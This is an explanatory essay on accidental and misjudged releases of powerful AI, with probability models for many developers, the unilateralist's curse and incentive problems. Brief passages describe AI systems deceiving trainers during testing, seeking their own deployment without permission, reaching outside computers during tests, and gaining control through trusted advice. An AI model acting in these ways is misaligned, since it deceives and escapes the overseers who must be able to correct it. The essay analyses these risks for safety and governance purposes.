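# Can every developer of powerful AI be relied on to take enough care? Careless and accidental release

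## What accidental release means and what adequate care would be

An accidental release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system happens when the system or its actions reach the outside world without anyone deciding that they should. Many organisations now build powerful AI systems, which is a worry if any one of them can let out a dangerous system, because the care of all the others would then not help. Sotala (2016) made roughly this argument in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, writing that a cautious group's success in containing its AI may be of limited benefit if another group later builds one and sets it free.

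The short form of the argument leaves out two conditions, that a single release is enough to do the harm and that nobody outside the developer can stop the harm once the system is out. If either condition fails, the other developers' care matters too, because ten leaks of a system that can do only limited damage are worse than one. Most writers who make the argument have in mind systems far more capable than those of their day.

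### Weights, release and copying

A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains models near the best of their time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which make up the model. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer keeps a good deal of control over a model as long as the weights stay on its own machines. In internal use, staff run the model for research, tests or daily work, before a public release or without one. In a public release through a hosted service, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can withdraw such a model, restore the previous version or block a type of request, though it cannot undo harm the model has already done. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes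 the weights for anyone to download. It can later delete its download page, but it cannot withdraw or change copies that others have downloaded.

AI systems are also cheap to copy. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, made this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. Even if the first such system were expensive to develop, they wrote, its owners or anyone else with access could copy it cheaply, and it could spread quickly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, applied the same reasoning to leaks and hacks, and thought that making a system publicly available would be nearly impossible to reverse.

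A leak of weights can therefore have the same result as an open-weight release. It may be worse in one respect, because the developer may have tested the model only for use behind its own controls, whereas a developer that plans to publish the weights can test the model with that in mind.

Using a system internally, before any formal release, also carries risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long analysis of how AI systems might come to seek power against their makers' wishes, treats failures before deployment (putting the system to use in the world) as preferable to failures after it, other things equal. Developers generally control a system better during training and testing, and some tests deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. But a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm even then, and close monitoring might not catch every case. A system that deceived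 its trainers during testing would probably continue to deceive them after deployment, when it had more influence. If it also keeps learning while in use, training and deployment become harder to tell apart.

### Four routes out

A model's weights can get out through a leak, when somebody stores a file where outsiders can reach it, or through theft, when an intruder copies it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that classifies in detail how a catastrophic system might come into use, distinguishes "accidental release" from "unauthorized release". The first is a haphazard mistake by the development team that enables others to deploy the system. The second is when hackers, soldiers or terrorists take the system and run it, perhaps without knowing that it is dangerous. Theft is deliberate on the thief's part, but it is accidental from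 the developer's side because the developer never decided to release anything.

A developer can also ship a faulty model or update. It intends a release, but the version that goes out has a bug or a setting that nobody meant to change. The mistake can be very small. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers, while tidying code, flipped the sign of the reward, the score that steers a model during training, and the model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight. This happened in training, but the same kind of mistake in an update to a live service would reach its users.

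An accidental release can also happen without the model's weights moving. Researchers might give a model tools and some network access for a test, and the model might use them on computers outside the test. *ARCHES* lists the extreme case, in which a running system acquires its own deployment as a goal and finds a way to achieve it without permission. A model without that goal might still go through somebody else's computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The researchers can stop the run, but that doesn't undo what the model has already changed or copied elsewhere.

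In a misjudged release, unlike an accidental one, the team releases the system on purpose because it mistakenly believes the system is safe enough. *ARCHES* distinguishes two such mistakes. Developers may fail to see how powerful the system is or will become, which the agenda calls "unrecognized prepotence" (a prepotent system is one whose transformative effect on the world humanity could not stop). Or they may recognize its power but overestimate how well its behaviour fits human interests. Better containment would not help in either case, because every procedure may have worked as intended up to the final judgement.

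One can tell a faulty shipment from a misjudged release by asking whether the team released what it had approved. A release can be both, as when a team drops a test to meet a deadline and then ships a fault that the test would have caught.

### Where the argument comes from

Sotala and Yampolskiy end their account of the danger with the claim that making only some AGIs safe is not enough to avoid catastrophe, which they call a "frequently forgotten point". Any proposal also needs a way to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe when built or unable to do considerable harm. The second option allows for some developers being careless while others limit the damage.

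One proposal in the survey is confinement, which means keeping a system in a closed environment and limiting its contact with the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy regard it as a useful first line of defence against less advanced systems. But they doubt that owners would keep a useful system confined, since it would serve them better if it were free to act. Their main example is high-frequency trading, where programs decide within fractions of a second and waiting for a human check would lose the trade.

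Sotala developed this into a reply to critics. The critics complained that stories of AI catastrophe need a long series of events, each of which must happen. He answered that there are several paths to the same outcome and that blocking one of them leaves the rest open. Escape was only one path, and the creators might simply let the system go. In 2018 Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, listed five reasons why they might:

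- economic benefit or competitive pressure;
- criminal or terrorist aims;
- ethical or philosophical conviction, for instance that confining the system is wrong;
- confidence that the system is safe, because it is too weak to do harm or because it has the right values;
- desperation, as with someone close to death who gambles on the system's help.

Of these, confidence corresponds to a misjudged release, and its two forms match the two mistakes in *ARCHES*. A creator who acts under competitive pressure or in desperation may know the danger and accept it. Sotala also described a case that no account of release covers, because the system gains control while still confined. A company asks the system only for advice, the advice has never been wrong, and nobody will risk their job by going against it.

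Hendrycks and colleagues shifted attention from the creators' motives to the organisations they work in. They divide catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and systems that escape human control. Under organisational failures, they argue that accidents happen even where nobody is malicious and no rival is pressing. Their examples come from other industries. At Chernobyl in 1986, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. They add that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands how AI models work inside. The comparison supports the view that good intentions and expertise are not enough, but it gives no estimate of how often AI developers should expect accidents.

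### Krueger's objection to the word "accident"

David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *ARCHES*, objects to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that "accident" suggests an unpredictable effect, when the risk is obvious and people have not taken it seriously enough, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by somewhat selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. He compares the problem to climate change and calls most of the risk "structural". Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had set out the structural perspective in *Lawfare* in 2019 for dangers that fit neither category, such as the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence.

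Several researchers defended the word "accident" in the comments under his post. John Wentworth wrote that accidents in engineering and industry are usually obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted a term for a catastrophe that the people who switched the system on did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about people who want one.

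Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but he still had a practical worry that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push developers towards less caution. He also clarified that he objects mainly to treating the pair of terms as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed with him about that.

The defenders seem right about ordinary usage. An accident can be somebody's fault, and *ARCHES* itself likens accidental release to a nuclear meltdown, which nobody intends but someone is responsible for. If "accidental" means only that nobody decided on the release, calling a release accidental doesn't settle who is to blame or what pressure they were under. Krueger's practical worry remains, however, and the cases that Hendrycks and colleagues give do not fully answer it. They include the space shuttle *Challenger* among the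 disasters that happened without strong competition, but they also describe a launch culture at NASA in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety, which suggests that schedule pressure can compromise safety even in an organisation without a rival.

### Two standards of care

There are two different standards for whether developers take enough care. Under the first, a developer takes enough care if its precautions are reasonable, given what it knows, how burdensome the precautions are and what other developers do. Courts judge negligence in a similar way. Under the second, developers take enough care if their precautions together keep the total risk at a level that society would accept. Only the second is adequate care in the sense that matters for the claim about many developers. It requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a single firm has no standing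 to decide that for everyone and can't fully see the risks its rivals are running.

Even if every developer met the standard of reasonable care, the total risk could still be too high. The most obvious reason is that small risks add up across many developers. *ARCHES* illustrates a less obvious reason with a hypothetical case. Group A deploys a powerful system to manage an online machine-learning service. The system is not a threat to humanity, because it lacks one key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm, and Group A's system learns about it and acquires the missing ability. Each group might have passed a fair review of its own product, because the danger came from the combination and reviewing either product alone would not have revealed it.

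People can also come to treat whatever is customary as reasonable care. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended easy, off-the-shelf confinement software, partly because a team that stumbled on AGI might have invested little in security. They were cautious about this recommendation because a team running elementary confinement might believe it had done its duty.

Anthropic (2026), the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, has since written the difference between the two standards into its own rules. On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic writes there that what matters to society is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole. It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without strong ones, this could lead to a less safe world, in which "the developers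 with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, those recommendations are the measures Anthropic thinks the whole frontier industry would need to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. One of them is that developers whose models reach certain levels of capability should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

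This reasoning serves the interests of a company under competitive pressure, because it excuses the company from precautions that its rivals do not take, but it could still be correct. If the developers with the weakest protections do set the pace, one firm's pause may achieve little. The firm can then act reasonably by its own standards while the total risk stays above what it would call low. GovAI notes that in the earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had presented some of the current industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments.

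## How the number of developers raises the risk

Accidental and misjudged releases both become more likely as the number of developers grows. Each extra developer adds its own chance of an accident, so an accident somewhere in the industry can be likely even when each developer's chance in any one year is small. Misjudged releases become more likely because a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates the benefits of going ahead.

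### Adding up small chances

Let p be the chance that a developer has an accidental release in a given year. Suppose for now that n developers all have the same p, and that an accident at one has no bearing on the others. A developer gets through one year without an accident with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so it gets through T years with probability (1 − p)^T, and all n developers get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(nT). The chance of at least one accident is the remainder:

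1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If ten developers each have a 1% chance of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is about 63%. This is because the chance of getting through all hundred developer-years without an accident is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A lone developer with the same yearly chance would face just under a 10% chance of an accident over the decade. It would take about 69 years to reach even odds of an accident, while the ten together would take about seven.

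A developer in this example may be taking far too little care, even though it will probably go a working lifetime without an accident and many people would call that reasonable care. If society would accept no more than a 1% chance of an accident from all ten developers over ten years, each would have to reduce its yearly chance to about one in ten thousand.

Biologists have argued over the same calculation. Klotz (2015) used it to estimate the chance that a laboratory-acquired infection would escape into the community from at least one of 30 laboratories, twice the number that the US National Institutes of Health funded to work on altered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. At a yearly chance of 0.2% per laboratory, a figure from US government data, a single laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape over ten years, and the 30 together have a 45% chance. If the yearly chance is 0.02%, the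 chance for all 30 falls to about 6%. If it is one in a million, which Klotz took from an analysis by the virologist Ron Fouchier, the chance falls to 0.03%. *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, a post Klotz co-wrote, gives a higher estimate, an 80% chance of at least one escape from 42 laboratories within 12.8 years, which implies about 0.3% per laboratory per year.

Almost all of the disagreement is about p. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give pathogens new abilities, reports widely differing estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fouchier started from some of the same accident data but allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and he estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years.

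*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* also makes the point that low yearly risks grow large across many facilities and years. It cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems able to cause a catastrophe, so the 1% in the example is only an illustration, and the formula is more useful for showing how the total risk changes with n, T and p than for making predictions.

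### One careless developer among ten

Developers differ in how careful they are. The formula can allow for this by multiplying together each developer's own chance of getting through the period, instead of raising a single number to a power.

Suppose that nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of an accident per year and a tenth has a 10% chance. Over ten years, the nine have a 91% chance of avoiding any accident and the tenth has a 35% chance, so the chance of at least one accident is about 68%. Eliminating the nine developers' risk would lower this only to 65%, while reducing the tenth's yearly risk to 0.1% would lower it to 9.5%.

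The result depends on how unequal the developers are. When all ten have a yearly chance of 1%, making any one of them perfect lowers the total from 63% to about 60%. When the yearly chances are small, the total depends almost entirely on their sum. That sum is 10 percentage points for the equal group and 10.9 for the unequal one, so their totals are close, at 63% and 68%. In the unequal group, a single developer accounts for more than nine tenths of the sum.

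*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a starker example, involving people or organisations able to engineer a plague that would end civilisation. If 2,755 such entities each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation this way every year, its median lifespan would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% chance instead, the median would drop to 4.2 years.

An average can completely hide the risk from the least careful developers. If a survey found that nine out of ten developers had excellent practices, those nine would be the ones who contribute least to the risk.

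### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have terms for outcomes that depend on the worst or the best performer. Public goods benefit everyone, whoever pays for them, and the usual assumption was that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough.

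Preventing releases is close to a weakest-link problem when one developer is much more careless than the rest. It is never purely one, because the nine careful developers in the example still add a few points of risk. Some other parts of AI safety look more like best-shot goods. If one research group found a reliable way to detect a dangerous model, or to repair the damage after a release, everyone could use it.

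Hirshleifer's main result is that people who provide a public good voluntarily tend to provide too little of it, but the shortfall is much milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and worse under the best-shot rule. A person whose own link is the weakest cannot rely on anyone else's effort, so they are hurt by their own skimping. Under the best-shot rule, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to provide the good.

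Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Each person weighs the cost of extra effort against the benefit of a system that is more likely to work. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends only on the lowest effort, so nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best for society, however many people are involved. But they can also get stuck at the same low effort, because nobody gains by improving alone.

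When costs differ, the person with the highest cost of effort relative to its benefit sets the level of effort for everyone. Adding people makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include someone with even higher costs. The group makes less effort than is socially best, because the best level depends on the average cost rather than the highest.

Laboratory evidence supports Hirshleifer's theory, but only under favourable conditions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found results that strongly matched the theory's prediction that people free ride least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. But their players moved in sequence. According to Varian, this lets people avoid the low-effort trap in a weakest-link game, because the first to move knows that the second will match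 a sensible effort.

AI developers see only part of one another's precautions. Taking care is a heavier burden for some than for others, and some would lose more from a disaster, though most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition may also increase the burden for a developer that is behind. Varian's case of unequal participants therefore seems a better guide to the industry than the case of identical participants.

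### When failures have a common cause

The formula multiplies probabilities because it assumes accidents are independent. In practice, several developers might use the same flawed software or, as happened in 2026, the same outside contractor for tests. A single fault can then cause accidents at many of them at once.

For a given p, this makes it less likely that any accident happens. In the extreme case, ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident, but all ten always fail together. The chance of at least one accident over ten years is then under 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if they failed independently. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases, but here they would come ten at a time. That is better if the first release already does all the harm. It may be worse if the releases do separate damage and responders can handle only a few at once.

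Sharing a supplier or a tool can also change p itself. A good shared safeguard could lower every developer's chance of an accident, and a new shared weakness could raise it. Whether shared tools improve safety therefore depends on their quality as well as on the correlation they create.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect to a common cause. Suppose the true yearly chance seems equally likely to be 2% for every developer or practically zero for every developer. The total over ten years would be about 87% in the first case and practically zero in the second, which averages to about 43%. Putting the average yearly chance of 1% into the formula gives 63%, which is too high. A better estimate would calculate the total for each plausible value of p and then average the totals.

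### The unilateralist's curse

A misjudged release comes from a mistaken decision rather than a failed procedure. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that when any one of several people can act alone, the one who most overrates the benefit decides for all.

In their model, each of N agents can undertake some initiative, and each wants to do so only if it would be good for everyone. The initiative has a true value V*, which may be negative. No agent knows V*. Each one forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error of its own, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors (the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount), an agent wrongly acts on a harmful initiative with probability

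p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This has the same form as the accident formula, with a misjudgement in place of a mishap.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard error below zero, so a developer releases the system only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard error. A single developer does this 16% of the time, and at least one of five does it 58% of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong release for several group sizes, both for this system and for one whose true value is two standard errors below zero.

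| Number of judges | True value one standard error below zero | True value two standard errors below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The last column shows that the curse is much weaker when the harm is obvious, that is, large relative to developers' errors. A catastrophic system could still belong in the middle column if developers had a very poor idea of what it would do.

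No agent in the model is selfish or biased, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, but the highest estimate, which is the one that leads to action, tends to get further above it. This closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

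Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland. The unilateralist's curse is most serious when nobody can reverse the action, as with an open-weight release.

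The table also assumes that the errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and use some of the same tests, so they will probably share some of their mistakes. If half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a source that all five share, the 58% falls to about 41%. But as with accidents, when the shared error is large, several developers will misjudge the system together, and comparing their assessments will not reveal the mistake.

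### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who can act alone and means to serve the common good should become less likely to act, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

People can share their data and reasoning before deciding, which may remove the disagreement. This works only if they know who else could act and can talk to them. Sharing can also be dangerous when the information itself is hazardous, as it might be if developers had to tell each other how a model could help somebody build a weapon. And people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

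A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so an agent inclined to go ahead should ask what the initiative is probably worth *given that everyone else thought it a bad idea*. In the paper's example, the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and the best policy for four agents is to act only when their estimate is at least one standard error above zero. If the true value is one standard error below zero, this policy reduces the chance that somebody wrongly acts from 50% to about 9%. If the true value is one standard error above zero, somebody still acts about 94% of the time.

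The remaining way is for agents to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Almost any rule that names a single decision-maker would remove the bias, and the paper's deliberately silly example is to let the tallest person choose. With five agents and an action whose true value is one standard error below zero, such a rule lowers the chance of a wrong action from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote lowers it to about 3%. If no vote is possible, each agent can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to agree.

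Existing institutions can do the same job. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws help less when an initiative affects the whole world, because the most permissive country may then take the role of the most optimistic agent.

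Voting raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot act because they thought the initiative was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among frontier developers would leave out anyone who had declined to build such systems for safety reasons, along with the far larger number of people a release would affect.

### Would rational people fall for it?

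*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies a 1998 result by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that much informal talk about the unilateralist's curse overlooks that a thoughtful person can correct for it on their own. If so, the curse might afflict only careless thinkers.

The essay's example is a group of scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right more often than not. Suppose they all follow their impressions. One scientist's decision to publish then matters only if all the others stay silent, which would mean that they all formed negative impressions. With five scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, one positive impression against four negative ones leaves less than a 4% chance that publication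 is good. A scientist who favours publication should therefore stay silent, so following one's own impression cannot be a stable policy.

Always staying silent is not a stable outcome either. If everyone did so, scientists could learn nothing from each other's silence, and each would again have reason to follow a positive impression. In the stable outcome, scientists with a positive impression publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who care equally about both kinds of mistake, those with a positive impression publish about 15% of the time.

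Rational scientists do better than naive ones, but still much worse than scientists who can meet and vote. If all 15 naively followed their impressions, at least one would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. If they act rationally and settle into the stable mixture, this happens about 43% of the time, and adding more scientists barely changes the figure. With a majority vote, it happens less than 2% of the time.

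*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight main experiments, with 1,518 participants, on whether real people make the correction. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often went ahead when their evidence made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. As a result, somebody in the group usually acted too often.

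Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome and sometimes decline to act even when acting looks right. This tendency reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The heads of the handful of frontier developers roughly fit that description.

One of the games shows how far people fall short. Kunal Baldava built a simulation of it and describes the rules in *Unilateralist*. A reward lies in one of two boxes. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Each player decides in advance how reliable a hint must be before acting on it, then gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%.

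Baldava fitted simple curves to the experimental data. By those curves, the best policy is to demand a hint that is about 75% reliable in a group of three, 90% in a group of ten and 97% in a group of fifty. The players demanded about 76% in a group of three and only about 77% in a group of fifty. Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar made them more cautious by about four points. For ten players and a dollar prize, the curve for actual behaviour gives about 80%, well short of the best policy's 90%. These are one modeller's approximations, but they suggest that people hardly adjust to the number of others who could act.

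Playing a game for a dollar is very different from deciding whether to release an AI system, and a developer's leaders have commercial interests that the players lacked. The mechanism did at least appear in the experiments, where the players shared a goal.

### Has acting alone mostly been good?

The principle of conformity fits awkwardly with history, since Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

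*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from an online forum, lists people whose independent action did great good, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already hold people back, and that a general principle of deference would hold them back further. According to the essay, opponents of a particular action should argue from the specific harm it would do, and people already understand the danger where special caution is due, as with weapons technology.

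Some of these examples do not fit the model. Tubman and Schindler acted against people whose aims they rejected, whereas the curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Excluding such cases weakens the objection, but it also limits where the curse applies. AI developers don't all share one view of the common good, and some of their disagreements are about values and money rather than facts.

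The 2013 paper offers two explanations for how the curse could be real even though past outcomes have mostly been good. Strong pressure to conform may have made people act alone too rarely, so that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount. In that case, removing the curse while the pressure remains could make matters worse. Alternatively, humanity may have been lucky. The outcomes of many innovations may depend on a single underlying fact, whether new knowledge is on the whole good for people. A long run of successes would then be closer to one winning bet than to hundreds of independent ones, and would be weaker evidence than it seems about a technology of a different kind.

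The paper also raised the concern that a norm that helps a group stay united helps harmful groups too. A criminal cartel, for example, is less dangerous if its members keep defying the group. In AI, a norm that developers should defer to one another might serve the largest companies better than the public.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but says that in practice institutions often deal with the curse already, even when individuals ignore it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to catch bad drugs. Similarly, individual entrepreneurs can be too optimistic while the market as a whole benefits from their attempts.

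Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies, because society has not built later stages to catch mistakes there. He named future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Limiting the argument this way seems right. The chemist can safely be optimistic because a later test can stop the drug, but when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, there is nobody after it to stop the release.

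### When one refusal can block a benefit

If any one of several people can *prevent* an initiative, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as a reversed form of the curse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

The same arithmetic applies when five reviewers must all approve a system's release. If the system's true value is one standard error above zero, there is a 58% chance that at least one reviewer will wrongly refuse. If the system is harmful by the same amount, the chance that all five will wrongly approve it is about one in ten thousand.

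A universal veto therefore protects very strongly against wrong releases, but it makes wrong refusals more likely. It makes sense where a wrong release could be catastrophic and a wrong refusal would mainly cause delay. It makes much less sense for an ordinary product, or where the blocked system would itself protect people from other dangers. A majority vote of the five reviewers would wrongly refuse the good system about 3% of the time and would wrongly approve the bad one equally often.

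A veto also has to cover everyone who could release the system. A developer that holds back a model prevents nothing if a rival soon releases an equivalent one, so the most optimistic developer still decides whether such a system is released.

### How many developers can build such a system

There is no agreed count of frontier developers, because the number depends on how close to the best a model has to be for its developer to count. In late 2026 a strict count would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A looser one would add Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi in China, for a total of about ten.

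If each developer has a 1% chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is 26% with three developers and 63% with ten developers. The risk also starts at different times for different developers. If one of the leading developers builds the first dangerous system, only that developer can release such a system at first, and the others add to the risk as they catch up.

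Open-weight models may not take long to match the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that they trail by about four months. Over ten years, a four-month delay hardly reduces the number of developer-years. But this lag is an average, so it may differ for particular dangerous abilities, and it could widen if training became much more expensive or if companies stopped publishing their best weights.

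The short lag also changes which model of risk applies. Companies that publish their weights do so deliberately, so the relevant danger is that one of them misjudges a release, and that risk depends on how many such companies are near the frontier. If five of them each judged independently whether a model was safe to publish, and the model was in fact one standard error worse than harmless, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would publish it, as in the earlier example.

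The lag makes an accidental leak of a leading developer's weights less important, because the leak would only bring forward by a few months what others were going to publish anyway. But it also means that even perfect security at a leading developer would delay public access to such a model by only those few months, unless the trailing companies also held back their models.

### Whether one release is enough

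The calculations so far have treated any release as the bad outcome, but a release leads to catastrophe only if it causes harm that nobody can contain. If the chance of that is q for each release, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^(nT). With ten developers, ten years, p at 1% and q at 10%, this is 9.5%, far below the 63% chance of at least one release. Reducing q by a factor of ten, for instance with better defences, lowers the total as much as every developer taking enough care to reduce p by a factor of ten.

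If each release does limited harm, the chance of at least one release matters less than the expected number of releases, which is the sum of all developers' yearly chances over the period. Each developer's care then matters in proportion to that developer's share of the total.

The harm from a release also depends on who else has the system. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game to model a developer's choice between a public release, which gives a new AI model to attackers and defenders at once, and a "pre-release", which gives it to defenders first and leaves attackers one generation behind. For each step in a series of successive models, the paper drew the uncertain inputs at random 150 times. Pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The figure was highest for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which brought the largest jump in offensive ability.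 For that step, the median head start for defenders was 12 rounds of the game.

The model supports the view that the order and timing of release matter, as well as whether to release at all, and that giving defenders a head start can prevent some of the harm. Its rounds do not translate directly into months, and it covers contests between attackers and defenders, so it has little bearing on a system that would itself resist human control. The head start also depends on the developer controlling who gets the AI model first. If the weights leak or someone steals them before defenders have finished preparing, attackers may get the same AI model without waiting a generation.

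## How competition and cost lower the care a developer takes

A developer can lower its yearly chance of an accident through testing, security staff and slower releases, but these all take money or time. Even a developer that fully understands the danger may take less care than society would want, because it pays for the precautions itself while other people bear most of the harm.

### What a firm can lose

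Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion correctly estimates that it has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But the firm can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, even if a court would order it to pay for all the damage. If safeguards costing $4 billion would remove the risk, adding them would leave society as a whole $6 billion better off and the firm's owners at least $3 billion worse off.

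Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Here the problem gets worse as the firm gets smaller. A developer worth $10 billion that ran the same risk would have an expected loss of at most $10 million, a thousandth of society's. For a developer about to run out of money, the expected loss would be close to zero.

The people who run the firm would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to take care that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers why they go ahead anyway. He thinks they are aware of the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and both signed a 2023 open letter on extinction from AI. Häggström suggests several motives, including market incentives,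 a company culture of "we can handle it", and the belief that if one company doesn't build the technology, another will. He admits that this is speculation about their psychology.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts also see a gap between who can prevent the harm and who would suffer it. They surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts held general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible for dealing with the risk. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, where people take more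 risk because others would suffer the harm.

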